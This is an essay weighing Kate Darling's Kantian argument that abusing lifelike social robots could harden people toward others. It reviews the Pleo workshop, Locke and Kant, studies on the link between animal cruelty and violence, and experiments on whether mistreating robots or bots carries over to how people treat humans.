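# The link between animal cruelty and human violence as an argument against abusing lifelike robots

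## Darling's argument and its source in Kant

People who are cruel to animals are more likely to be violent towards other people. Researchers call this association "the link", and many people take it to mean that the cruelty leads to the violence. Kate Darling, who studies robots and the law at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), drew on that belief to argue that abusing lifelike robots might harden people too, and that lawmakers might one day have reason to restrict it. Her argument concerns what abuse does to the abuser, so it does not depend on whether robots can feel anything.

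### The workshop in Geneva

In February 2013 Darling and Hannes Gassert, an organiser of the Lift conference in Geneva, ran a workshop on robot abuse. They used Pleo, a toy baby dinosaur with rubbery green skin, big eyes, a camera and microphones. When its tilt sensor detects that someone has lifted it by the tail, Pleo squirms and whimpers, and the whimpering gets louder the longer it hangs there.

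Darling's *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021), an excerpt from her book *The New Breed*, has the fullest account of the afternoon. About thirty people split into five groups with one Pleo each. They played with the robots, named them, and dressed them in pipe cleaners and construction paper for a fashion show. After 45 minutes, Darling and Gassert had the groups leash the robots to the table legs and go for coffee. When everyone came back, the organisers announced that the dinosaurs had tried to escape and needed a beating. Nobody would hit one hard. One participant picked up her group's Pleo so that no one could strike it. Another took out the batteries and sheepishly explained that she wanted to spare it the pain.

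Then Darling and Gassert uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. They had expected at least a few people to say that the robot was only a toy, but everyone refused to harm the robots. They offered to let a group save its own robot if a member took the hammer to another group's. A woman agreed, but she stopped mid-swing, bent down to pet the robot, and found she couldn't hit it. One man took the hatchet to his own group's Pleo only after Darling and Gassert threatened to destroy all the robots.

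Other accounts differ in the details. Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013) quotes Darling as saying there were four groups, while Zuckerman's *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, a report of a talk she gave in November 2013, describes six robots and a room of legal scholars. These differences matter little because the workshop was not an experiment, as Darling herself says. The participants were watching one another, and the toys were expensive. In the discussion afterwards, most of them thought that legal protection for robots would be ridiculous. The workshop showed only that participants were reluctant to harm the robots, and nobody checked whether the man with the hatchet treated people more roughly afterwards.

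The Pleo workshop does illustrate the kind of machine Darling has in mind. Pleo is a social robot, a physical robot with some autonomous behaviour that is designed to interact with people through social cues. Darling offered lawmakers a similar definition in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and by 2016 she had added the requirement that the robot respond to mistreatment in a lifelike way. In *Automation in healthcare*, Fosch-Villaronga (2019) connects this requirement with the Pleo workshop and doubts that the requirement suits social robots in general. It matters for Darling's purposes, though, because kicking a machine that doesn't react has little resemblance to hurting an animal.

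The participants were also anthropomorphising, which means attributing feelings, intentions or other human qualities to something that may lack them. People can do this even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Everyone in the Geneva room agreed that Pleo was an unfeeling machine. Some owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, told researchers that they put it out of the room while they changed clothes. A US Army colonel called off a test of a six-legged mine-clearing robot because he could not bear to watch it drag itself along on its last leg.

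Darling also retells a small test from the radio programme Radiolab, in which six children of about seven or eight held three things upside down. They could hold a Barbie doll more or less until their arms got tired. They put a live hamster back after eight seconds on average, and held a Furby, a furry toy that plays the words "Me scared" when turned upside down, for about a minute. A test of six children proves very little, but the result would fit an explanation from the psychologist Sherry Turkle. In her account, a child who comforts a doll knows that she is pretending and can stop when she likes, but she responds less voluntarily to a robot that acts needy.

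### Locke, Kant and indirect duties

The idea that cruelty to animals makes people crueler to one another dates back at least to John Locke's *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), as the sociologist Arnold Arluke notes in *Just a Dog* (2006). Locke had noticed that children often torment young birds and butterflies with apparent pleasure. He wanted parents to stop this because habitually tormenting and killing animals would gradually "harden their minds even towards men". As support, he cited the practice of excluding butchers from juries in capital cases.

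Locke thought cruelty was learned rather than natural. He believed children pick it up from adults who laugh when a child hits someone, and from history lessons that make heroes of conquerors. He therefore saw it as a habit that practice builds and training can undo. He praised a mother who let her daughters keep dogs, squirrels and birds, and who treated any neglect of the animals as a serious fault.

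Immanuel Kant took up the idea in the following century, in the lectures that survive as *Lectures on Ethics*, and made it part of a theory of duty. He told his students that people have no direct duties to animals, since animals are not self-conscious and exist as means to human ends, but that people do have indirect duties concerning them. An indirect duty concerns how a person treats a thing, but the person owes the duty to himself or to other people, not to the thing.

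Kant gives the example of a man who shoots his dog because it has grown too old to work. Kant argues that the man does not fail in any duty to the dog, because a dog cannot judge. But the dog's long and faithful service is analogous to human service, which deserves a reward, and by shooting the dog the man damages in himself the humanity he ought to show towards other people.

Kant makes two separate claims, one causal and one about duty. The causal claim is that whoever is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". His support for it is thin. He cites Hogarth's engravings *The Stages of Cruelty* (1751), a cautionary tale in which a child torments animals, then as a grown man runs over a child with his cart, and ends as a murderer. He also repeats the jury lore about butchers and adds doctors to it. The claim about duty is that people ought to be kind to animals for humanity's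 sake. If the causal claim is false, the duty loses most of its support, and *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* counts this as a central weakness of the theory.

Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, argues that this objection applies only to Kant's lectures, which survive in students' notes that he never authorised. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant placed the treatment of animals among a person's duties to himself as a moral being, so torturing an animal is wrong even if no other person ever suffers as a result. This argument still seems to depend on some psychology, because the duty is to preserve a feeling for others' suffering that Kant thought useful to morality, and it is hard to see how cruelty could violate the duty without weakening that feeling.

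Kant also argues in his lectures that destroying useful inanimate objects is wrong because somebody else may still have a use for them. This reason doesn't depend on whether the act hardens the person who does it. A strict reader of Kant might therefore consider smashing a Pleo merely wasteful. But Kant's argument links dogs to human beings by their resemblance, and the makers of social robots deliberately build in resemblance.

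### Darling's case for legal protection

Darling drew her 2012 article from a longer paper of the same title. She wrote the paper that April, before the workshop, for the We Robot conference in Miami, and later revised it as a chapter of the collection *Robot Law* (2016). She asks whether social robots could come to have limited legal protections like those animals have under cruelty laws, and gives two reasons why they might.

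Darling's argument rests partly on attachment. She argues that people protect the animals they relate to and pay little attention to biology. Parts of the United States have banned the slaughter of horses for meat, though no biological difference between horses and cows justifies treating them differently. Few people cared about the early campaigns to save the whales until recordings of whale song reached the public. If legislators already follow affection in this way, a public that had grown fond of its robots could ask for the same protection for them, regardless of what the robots are capable of.

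The other reason is that mistreating robots may affect how people treat living things. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robot pet partly because it was expensive, but also because the child might go on to kick the cat or another child. Darling suggests that a general rule against abusing such robots could similarly discourage harmful behavior across society. It could also spare a child who loves such a robot the sight of older children "torturing" one in the playground. She extends the worry to adults, who may subconsciously blur the difference between alive and lifelike. She then cites Kant's argument that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane persons, which she writes "logically extends" to robotic companions.

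The word "logically" is too strong, because the step from animals to robots is an analogy about human psychology, and a person who knows that Pleo runs on batteries may easily keep the two separate. Andy Sellars, a lawyer in the audience at Darling's 2013 talk, raised roughly this objection. According to Zuckerman, he could not get from the Pleo to his dog, and he thought stuffed animals would have worked just as well in the workshop. Darling replied that Turkle had found children do distinguish robots from stuffed animals, which answers his point about stuffed animals but not his doubt about the dog.

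Darling also conflates two ideas. She writes that our treatment of nonhumans reflects our morality and, in the same sentence, that it makes us inhumane. If cruelty merely reflects a bad character, it is a sign that a person is more likely to be violent, but it need not cause the violence. Preventing the cruelty would then do nothing for the people at risk. Kant's lectures contain both ideas, and Darling quoted both in the talk. She mentioned that some US states look into possible child abuse after a report of animal abuse, and asked whether robot abuse might likewise be evidence of deeper trouble. Perhaps it might. That would be a reason to keep an eye on people who abuse robots, but it would not justify a ban.

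Darling's own judgments of character were not entirely consistent. When a woman told her that she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person, Darling said yes. But when a man in the audience admitted that he had spent most of his teenage years blowing up Furbies in the woods, she excused him, saying that Furbies are annoying.

Darling presents her analysis as descriptive and does not call for legislation. She leaves that question to lawmakers and lists the difficulties they would face. They would have to define both mistreatment and a social robot, and a definition based on design would miss the mine-clearing robot, which was not designed to evoke the feelings people had for it. Any restriction would limit what owners may do with their property and cost money to enforce, and it might distort the market and discourage research. In a passage of the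 paper that *Silicon Rights* (2012) reproduces, Darling also raises the concerns that people might stop caring about the difference between real and fake, and that companies might exploit their customers' emotional bonds with robots.

The same passage explains why a legislature's choice between the two reasons matters. Those who think law should express what most people want could act on attachment alone, but anyone who thinks it should steer behaviour for the general good has to weigh benefits against drawbacks. The main benefit Darling can offer them is better conduct.

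### The argument in three premises

The reason from conduct is the one that leans on the link. Darling does not number its steps, but it needs three:

1. Cruelty to animals makes people more violent to people.
2. Abuse of lifelike robots would act on people in the same way.
3. The law may restrict conduct that has this effect.

The link does not establish premise 1, because the same association would appear if cruelty were only a marker for violence. Premise 2 is a claim about carry-over, meaning an effect of how someone treats a robot or program on how they later treat people or animals. Premise 3 is about how far the law should reach, which psychologists can't settle. If a study showed directly that kicking robots makes people violent, the argument would not need the animal case. Darling had no such finding to cite in 2012, so she had to rely on the animal case to make the robot case plausible.

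No premise requires a robot to feel. Premise 1 is about how cruelty affects the person who commits it. Premise 2 requires only that a robot resemble a living thing closely enough to have the same effect on whoever mistreats it, and premise 3 is meant to protect people. Proving that no robot will ever feel anything would therefore not weaken the argument. If a robot did feel, that would be a separate reason to protect it.

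### Darling's later doubts

Darling has since become much more careful about the causal claim. In *The New Breed*, she calls the connection between cruelty to animals and other forms of cruelty persistent, but grants that animal abuse "could just be an indicator". She adds that studies have reached conflicting results on whether abusing animals in childhood makes people more violent later, and that specialists disagree about it.

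She went further in an interview with the philosopher Evan Selinger, *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* (2021). She thanked him for allowing that her views might have changed, and agreed that the question is empirical and still unanswered. She said that nineteenth-century campaigners argued that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people because they could not persuade society to protect animals by law for the animals' own sake. According to Darling, they had no evidence for this claim, and it caught on because it appealed to prejudices about the lower classes.

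Darling's conclusion from that history is a little awkward for her own position. She wants evidence to guide the rules on robots, but she expects feelings to decide them, with protection only for the robots that people find sympathetic. This prediction relies on people's attachment to robots and hardly depends on the claim that abusing robots hardens people.

In 2023 Darling returned to the subject in BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, where she leaves two possibilities open. Repeated exposure might desensitize people, weakening their normal emotional response to suffering or signs of it. A child who grows up kicking a robot dog might then find it easier to kick a real one. Alternatively, a robot that writhes and screams might give people a healthy outlet for aggression that harms no living being. Most players of violent video games seem to keep the game separate from real life.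 Darling suspects that a robot with a body may be different, because people respond so readily to physical movement, but she doesn't claim to know.

Darling now writes that the Kantian argument is a good one only if enough evidence supports it. Until then, she would keep robot abuse away from impressionable children. For adults, she draws on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues in *Technology and the Virtues* that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots are not living well, because the activity cultivates none of the traits that make up human excellence. Vallor's objection would hold even if abusing robots never led anyone to abuse people.

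## Does cruelty to animals lead to violence against people?

Psychiatrists have treated cruelty to animals as a warning sign since at least the early 1960s, when John Macdonald described 100 patients at the Colorado Psychopathic Hospital who had threatened to kill someone. He thought three childhood behaviours marked out the most aggressive and sadistic of them: wetting the bed past the age of five, setting fires, and being cruel to animals. Clinicians call this combination the Macdonald triad, and some still use it to assess how dangerous a patient is.

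Macdonald's evidence was weak. Parfitt and Alleyne, in *Not the Sum of Its Parts* (2018), point out that his patients had made threats but had not necessarily hurt anyone. Macdonald conceded that the sample was too small to predict much, and in a book four years later he reported no significant association between homicide and any of the three behaviours.

Later studies of the triad had mixed results. Hellman and Blackman (1966) found that 23 of 31 psychiatric patients charged with violent crimes had shown triad behaviours as children, compared with 15 of 53 other patients. But Prentky and Carter (1984) found that only four of 206 sex offenders had shown all three behaviours, and that the triad did not convincingly predict adult violence. Bedwetting seems to be the weakest part of the triad, since it usually has a physical cause. Parfitt and Alleyne conclude that the triad is more useful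 as a sign of a troubled home or poor coping than as a predictor of later violence.

Early research on animal cruelty alone was just as divided. In *Childhood Cruelty to Animals and Later Aggression Against People* (1987, reprinted in 1998), Felthous and Kellert reviewed 15 studies, of which five found a link with later violence and ten did not. The five that found a link had measured repeated violence, which the other ten had not, and tended to use direct interviews. Felthous and Kellert thought the ten had missed a real association because of these differences in method. They may be right, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. An association found only among repeatedly violent people is also much narrower than Kant's claim that cruelty hardens whoever practises it.

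### Two explanations of the link

The violence graduation hypothesis, also called the progression hypothesis, is the claim that cruelty to animals leads to later violence against people. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* describes how this might happen. Young offenders try out abusive skills on animals and become desensitized, then carry both the skills and the desensitization over to people. The hypothesis is premise 1 of Darling's argument, stated in criminological terms.

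Researchers can test two predictions of the hypothesis. The cruelty should come before the violence, and it should predict violent crime better than it predicts shoplifting or drug offences, because the person has been practising hurting a living thing.

The rival hypothesis, deviance generalization, is that animal cruelty is one of many antisocial acts that the same people tend to commit, either because one act leads to another or because they all share causes. If it is right, cruelty may come before, after or alongside violence, and people who hurt animals should be about as prone to theft as to assault.

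The two hypotheses overlap more than is usually suggested. If "one leads to another," as deviance generalization holds, then cruelty can cause some violence along with other kinds of trouble. Evidence for deviance generalization therefore counts against a special path from animal to human victims, but it doesn't refute premise 1 by itself.

### Order and specificity

The sociologist Arnold Arluke and three colleagues tested both predictions in 1999 by comparing the criminal records of 153 animal abusers with those of 153 control participants. The abusers were more likely to have committed violent offences, but also property, drug and public disorder offences. The animal abuse was no more likely to precede the violence than to follow it.

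The result on specificity is the more reliable of the two. Parfitt and Alleyne note that the criminal records did not go back before the age of 17, so a boy who tortured cats at ten and first assaulted someone at twenty would not show up as a case of graduation, even though he fits the hypothesis.

In 2013 the psychologist Glenn Walters pooled earlier results in two meta-analyses. The first covered 14 studies that compared violent with non-violent prisoners and patients, and the violent group was significantly more likely to have a history of animal cruelty. This fits the idea that people graduate from hurting animals to hurting people, but the groups may have differed in many other ways that nobody had controlled for. The second covered five different studies and compared how well animal cruelty correlated with violent and non-violent offending. In male and mixed samples, it correlated equally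 well with both.

For *Testing the direct, indirect, and moderated effects of childhood animal cruelty* (2013), Walters used a study that first recorded whether 1,336 young offenders had been cruel to animals, then tracked their offending through ten further rounds of data collection. After he controlled for age, race, sex and early behaviour problems, cruelty predicted later aggressive crime and later crime for money equally well.

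Walters considers this finding inconsistent with the idea that cruelty desensitizes people to violence or prepares them for it, but that conclusion may be too quick. Someone who has stopped feeling much for others could find it easier to rob them as well as to hit them, and Kant worried about hardness in general. Walters also found that hostility and callousness accounted statistically for the connection between cruelty and later offending, and he left open the possibility that cruelty leads to offending by making people more hostile and callous. His data therefore count against the idea that cruelty to animals leads specifically to violence against people, but it could still harden people more generally.

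*Youthful animal abuse and later problem behavior outcomes* reports a similarly broad pattern among 2,538 members of American families, using data from 1977 to 2004. Those who had abused animals when young were more likely to commit serious offences later, but also to drink, use drugs and hold deviant beliefs.

### The case for graduation

The graduation hypothesis still has serious support. *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence* (Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera) reviews 32 studies from 1995 to July 2017 and concludes that the evidence supports both hypotheses. In the prison studies, men who had been repeatedly cruel to animals as children were more likely to have been repeatedly violent as adults.

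*Recurrent Childhood Animal Cruelty* (Hensley, Tallichet and Dutkiewicz, 2009) surveyed 180 inmates of a medium-security and a maximum-security prison. It asked how often each man had hurt or killed animals outside hunting, and how often he had committed murder or attempted murder, rape or attempted rape, assault, or robbery. Men who reported more childhood cruelty also tended to report more repeated violence, regardless of their race, education or where they grew up. All the childhood cruelty they reported came before their first reported violence. The graduation hypothesis predicts this order, but children can hurt animals years before they are likely to commit violent crimes, so the same order could easily appear even if the cruelty did not contribute to the violence.

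Other comparisons also support a link. Merz-Perez and Heide interviewed 45 violent and 45 non-violent offenders, and 56% of the violent offenders reported childhood cruelty to animals, compared with 20% of the non-violent ones. Wright and Hensley examined the cases of 354 serial murderers and found such a history in 75 of them, or 21%. That rate is high, but nearly four in five had no known history of cruelty. A study of murderers also cannot show how many children who are cruel to animals grow up to kill, though it must be a tiny fraction.

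Chan and Wong, in *Childhood and adolescent animal cruelty and subsequent interpersonal violence in adulthood* (2019), drew on more than 87 studies and found strong support for an increased risk of later violence. But both hypotheses predict this increase, so finding it in more studies doesn't help to choose between them.

Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera acknowledge weaknesses in the 32 studies they reviewed. Of these, 27 were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at one time, or retrospective, meaning they relied on people's accounts of the past. Prisoners may misremember or lie about what they did decades ago. Six of the papers used the same 180 inmates and another four used the same 261, so ten papers that seem to confirm one another draw their data from only two groups of men.

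The few studies in the review that followed people over time are more informative. In these, animal cruelty predicted later offending even after researchers adjusted for factors such as family income and the mother's education. It also predicted non-violent offending. The sociologist Clifton Flynn, cited in the review, warns that most children who abuse animals never become violent towards people, and that officials who forget this may stigmatise children needlessly.

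Slaughterhouses offer a different kind of evidence, which recalls Locke's example of butchers. *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?* describes work by Fitzgerald and colleagues (2009), who suggested that killing animals for a living might lead to violence against less powerful people, such as women and children. Most people presumably take these jobs for the wages and not because they enjoy hurting animals, so a cruel disposition is a less obvious explanation. But crime rates around a slaughterhouse do not show who committed the crimes, and a large plant can change a town in many other ways. Slaughter for food also falls outside the usual research definition of cruelty, which covers only socially unacceptable harm.

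### Police data and recent surveys

Newer research has much larger samples, but it hasn't settled whether cruelty to animals causes violence against people. In 2016 the first American states began sending the FBI separate data on animal cruelty. The criminologist Lynn Addington and Mary Lou Randour of the Animal Welfare Institute analysed more than 8,700 incidents from 2017 and 2018. About two-thirds were neglect, and only 3% of those involved another crime, compared with one in five incidents of intentional cruelty. In the intentional cases, about 40% of the additional offences were violent.

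The difference between neglect and intentional cruelty matters for Darling's argument because an owner who fails to feed a dog is not cruel in the sense Locke and Kant had in mind. Studies that combine the two could hide an effect of deliberate cruelty. Addington and Randour's *Using National Incident-Based Reporting System Data to Explore Animal Cruelty Incidents* (2024) reports 11,506 animal cruelty incidents of all types for 2020, of which 943 (8.2%) occurred with another crime. These figures include only crimes that police recorded in the same incident, so they cannot show what an abuser did years before or afterwards.

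According to *Adult-perpetrated Animal Abuse*, a review of research on adult abusers, people who are violent to their partners harm pets to control or intimidate those partners. This explains some of the overlap between animal cruelty and violence against people without assuming that hurting animals hardens the abuser. A man who kicks his wife's dog to frighten her, for example, is already abusing her and is using the dog to do it.

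Schweiger, in *From Childhood to Early Adulthood* (2026), used FBI data from 2023 on 7,553 offenders aged 6 to 30. Those under 18 committed a disproportionate share of the organised and sexual abuse of animals, while neglect became more common with age. But Schweiger compared people of different ages in a single year, so the data cannot show whether anyone moved from hurting animals to hurting people.

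Surveys of the general population avoid the bias that comes from studying prisoners. *Juveniles and Animal Abuse in Finland* (2024) reports on a representative sample of 5,674 adolescents, about 5% of whom had deliberately hurt an animal. Animal abuse was associated with bullying and property crime, but not with violent offending once the analysis accounted for other factors.

That counts somewhat against the graduation hypothesis, but it is little reassurance to anyone worried about cruelty, because bullying is also cruelty to people and, like animal abuse, usually has a weaker victim. Many earlier studies counted bullying as violence, which may partly explain why their results differ from the Finnish survey's.

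In *Intentional Harm to Animals* (2025), Bègue, Garcet and Weinberger surveyed 55,040 students in French higher education, and 6.4% said they had abused an animal. Abuse was more common among students who were callous, had trouble controlling their impulses, drank more, or had grown up with violence in the family. All of these could plausibly cause violence towards people too. Bègue and colleagues prefer general deviance to graduation as an explanation, partly because a survey taken at one time cannot test whether people progress from harming animals to harming people.

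### A marker or a cause

Cruelty to animals can be a strong marker for violence against people without causing any of it, as a hypothetical population shows. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 have an antisocial disposition. Of these, 30% abuse animals and 30% are violent to people, but those who abuse animals are no more likely to be violent than those who don't. Among the other 900 people, each rate is 2%, and the two are again independent. The expected numbers are as follows.

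| | People | Abuse animals | Violent to people | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial disposition | 100 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 18 | 18 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 48 | 48 | 9.36 |

Of the 48 animal abusers, 19.5% are violent, compared with about 4.1% of the 952 people who do not abuse animals. The abusers are nearly five times as likely to be violent, but their cruelty to animals causes none of the violence. The difference arises because most abusers have the antisocial disposition, compared with only a tenth of the whole population.

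Now suppose someone stops all 48 from ever touching an animal. Thirty of them still have the disposition, and nine of those thirty are still violent. The total number of violent people stays at 48, so stopping the abuse protects only the animals. A social worker would still have good reason to look into a report of animal abuse, because people in this population who abuse animals are more likely to be violent.

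The example assumes that cruelty has no effect, so it can't show that the real effect is zero. The same percentages could come from a population in which nobody has a special disposition, everyone starts with a 4.1% chance of being violent, and cruelty to animals raises it to 19.5%. A survey that recorded only cruelty and violence would give the same results for both populations. In the second one, though, stopping the cruelty would leave about seven fewer violent people out of 48. Real populations may well be somewhere in between, with shared causes producing much of the link and cruelty itself producing some of it.

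Comparing people with the same disposition is one way to separate these possibilities. Among the 100 antisocial people in the first example, 9 of the 30 animal abusers are violent, and so are 21 of the 70 others. Both rates are 30%, so animal abuse and violence are not linked within this group. Two studies that Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera describe fit this pattern. Walters and Noon studied delinquent youths in 2015, and Walters studied male sex offenders in 2017. They found no link between animal cruelty and later violence in either study, and in both they suggested that cruelty predicts offending because it goes with a fearless and disinhibited temperament.

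Callousness is harder to control for because it could be either a cause or a result of animal cruelty. If it is a cause, researchers should compare children who torment animals with equally callous children who don't. But if it is a result, that comparison would remove the effect they are looking for. To tell which it is, they would need to measure callousness before the cruelty began and again afterwards. Even then, something else, such as a violent father, might have caused any change. A randomized experiment could rule that out, but assigning children to torture animals would be unethical. Premise 1 therefore remains possible but unproven.

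## Does abuse of robots carry over to people and animals?

Even if cruelty to animals makes some people more violent, abusing robots might not, so premise 2 of Darling's argument needs separate support. Critics have attacked her analogy between robots and animals, and researchers have since run a few experiments that bear more directly on whether abuse of robots carries over.

### The analogy with animals

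Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, accept that people anthropomorphise and grow attached to both robots and animals. But they object to the comparison because robots, unlike animals, do not suffer. They expect that future robots will not suffer either, except in a metaphorical sense.

Animals feel pain and robots don't. That matters to whether robots deserve protection for their own sake, but premise 2 is about the person doing the kicking. The objection counts against premise 2 only if people know that robots feel nothing and this knowledge changes how abusing robots affects people. A man who kicks a dog has to ignore the fact that he is hurting it. If ignoring that fact is what hardens him, kicking a Pleo won't harden him, because the robot feels no pain for him to ignore.

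Paula Sweeney, a philosopher at the University of Aberdeen, takes this step and offers a different comparison. In *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (2021), she treats a social robot as a mechanical device with a fictional character laid over it. The designers supply some of the character through the robot's looks and movements, and the user imagines the rest. Someone who pities a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under the sofa is responding to wishes they imagine it has.

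In *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, Sweeney (2022) applies the model to Darling's argument. People leave a cinema in tears and are laughing about it minutes later, because they know nobody was really hurt. She expects distress at a damaged robot to fade the same way. If she is right, films and games are a better guide to the effects of robot abuse than pets are.

But unlike a cinema audience, someone who beats a robot commits the cruelty instead of just watching it. Sweeney grants that kicking a robot is physically much like kicking a person, but she thinks it would feel very different. A student who learned self-defence on a robot would first encounter sweat, warmth and soft flesh when fighting a human, and she compares fighting the robot to fighting a standard lamp. She also thinks that someone who enjoys wrecking robots is no more emotionally prepared to hurt a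 living thing than anyone else. That may be true, but she supports it by saying that nobody has shown otherwise.

Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, reply that abusing robots could affect people's character even if they don't believe that robots have feelings. People pity or despise characters in novels without thinking that the characters experience anything. A robot that staggers, tries to flee and begs bystanders for help might provoke pity or cruelty more strongly than a character in a novel does. Coghlan and colleagues think that young children would be the most affected, and that any carry-over might harm animals more than people, because the law protects animals less.

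This reply shows that premise 2 could be true even of people who know what a robot is. Desensitization would only have to weaken an automatic reaction to the signs of suffering, and people can have that reaction to a machine. The reply doesn't show whether kicking robots weakens the reaction, or whether any weakening would extend to real suffering.

Children may not share the knowledge that the objection relies on. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared how people judged a human boy and a humanoid robot, in three developmental studies with 415 participants and another study with 156 adults. The children generally thought robots had mental lives and moral standing, though older children were less willing to attribute experiences to them. A small child who kicks a robot dog believing it can feel the kick is much closer to cruelty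 than an adult who believes it can't.

Adults don't treat robot abuse as morally neutral either. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) compared reactions to two versions of a video in which a group of men torment a victim with a hockey stick and other weapons. The victim was an actor in one version, and animators replaced him with a robot in the other, leaving the abuse identical. The 68 people who saw the robot and the 59 who saw the man did not differ significantly in how acceptable they found the behaviour. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Viewers may also have judged the bullies' characters and paid little attention to the victim.

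The philosopher John Danaher thinks this debate over analogies is unnecessary. In *Are robots like animals?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), he disputes Johnson and Verdicchio's certainty that robots cannot suffer, but agrees with them that the animal analogy adds little to the argument about carry-over. He argues that people's interactions with robots may be unlike any others, so the evidence has to come from those interactions. He expects that evidence to be hard to get because violence has many causes, and he thinks it naive to expect robot abuse to have an outsized influence on it.

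### Who abuses robots

Darling recalls in BBC Science Focus that a man told her about a chatbot his company used to help new employees. One person was far more abusive to it than the others, and the man wanted to know whether this was a matter for human resources. Darling had no answer, but several studies suggest that people who are harsh to machines tend to be harsher in general.

*Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction* (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants had to strike a simple robotic object. The researchers varied whether the robot moved in a lifelike way and whether it came with a story, and they measured how long people hesitated. People with more empathic concern hesitated more, and the relationship was stronger when the robot had a story. Because the experiment measured empathy as a lasting trait, it offers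 some evidence about who hesitates to hit a robot, but it didn't test how hitting one affects a person.

In *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018) studied behaviour outside the laboratory, using 40 Twitter users who had tweeted at Bina48 or Sophia, two humanlike robots with their own accounts. Half had abused the robot, with remarks that ranged from calling it stupid to sexual, racist or violent comments. The researchers then read the 50 tweets closest in time to each user's message. On average, 15% of the abusive users' tweets were abusive, compared with 3% of the other users' tweets.

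That is a large difference (1.07 standard deviations), though it comes from only 40 people. Strait and colleagues suggest that the abusive users either had antisocial personalities or were going through a difficult time. Carry-over is a third possible explanation, but the study can't test it. For each user, the researchers combined 25 tweets from before the message to the robot and 25 from after it into one figure. Comparing the two sets would at least have shown whether users became more abusive after insulting a robot.

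Attitudes also predict who finds robot abuse funny. In *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues showed each of 417 people an 11-second video of a man shoving a victim against a table and then suffocating the victim with a plastic bag and a rope. The victim was either a human actor or NAO, a small humanoid robot. Viewers felt less sympathy for the robot than for the human. Across all the videos, people who were hostile to women or favoured social hierarchies tended to be more amused and to credit the victims with more capacity for experience, so their amusement doesn't seem to come from thinking the victim felt nothing.

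All three results would appear whether abusing robots made people worse or was only a marker for antisocial tendencies, as with cruelty to animals.

Kindness to animals may also go with kindness to robots. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites a finding by Chernyak and Gary that children with a dog at home treated robot dogs better than other children did. Any spillover here is from animals to robots, though, and premise 2 requires the reverse. Families that keep dogs may also raise their children differently from other families.

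### Experiments on carry-over

The obvious test of premise 2 would be to have some people abuse a robot and others treat it well, then measure how both groups treat a person or an animal. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Bartneck and Keijsers explain why even simpler experiments on robot abuse are difficult. Ethics boards may object, sophisticated robots are expensive to break, and people who know a researcher is watching want to make a good impression. If the researcher tells them to destroy the robot, the experiment may measure obedience rather than cruelty. Researchers therefore use milder acts, such as cutting a robot's power supply, insulting it or withholding money from it.

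Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. Participants had fewer qualms about shocking a robot than people have about abusing other people. This shows a difference in how people treat robots and humans. To support premise 2, the study would have to show that shocking the robot changed how participants treated people afterwards.

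The largest experiments on carry-over tested cooperation rather than abuse. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 American adults play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both do better if both cooperate. Participants first played ten rounds with a partner the researchers described as either a bot or a human. Each partner was actually a simple program that always cooperated, always acted selfishly, chose at random or copied the participant's last move. Participants then played ten rounds with a real person.

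Participants who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the real person afterwards. In the first of the two experiments, their odds of cooperating were about half those of the other participants (an odds ratio of 0.48). But they were also more likely to suspect that their new partner wasn't real, which might explain the result. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger changed how they paired people, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. The effect was smaller but still present, with an odds ratio of 0.74. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time would cooperate about 43% of the time.

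Empathy seems to explain part of this. In the second experiment, people who expected to play a bot reported less empathy for their partner before the game began, and those who felt less empathy cooperated less with the next person. People whose first partner always defected also gradually became less cooperative with their new partner, to a similar degree whether they thought the first partner was a bot or a human.

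These experiments make it harder to claim that people keep how they treat machines entirely separate from how they treat one another, but they fall far short of establishing premise 2. Choosing the selfish option in an online game isn't violence, the bots had no bodies, and nothing participants did to them looked like causing pain. Harrell and Traeger also adjusted for how cooperative each participant had been in the first ten rounds, so mistreating the bot doesn't explain the remaining effect. Merely interacting with a bot seems to have been enough. If so, people who are always polite to machines would be affected too, and preventing abuse would not prevent the effect.

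People also don't always act differently when they think they are dealing with a machine. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had three people and a bot play a repeated game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Cooperation depended on how the group's members behaved, not on whether they were human. But this study measured cooperation while the bot was in the group, whereas Harrell and Traeger measured what people did after the bot had gone.

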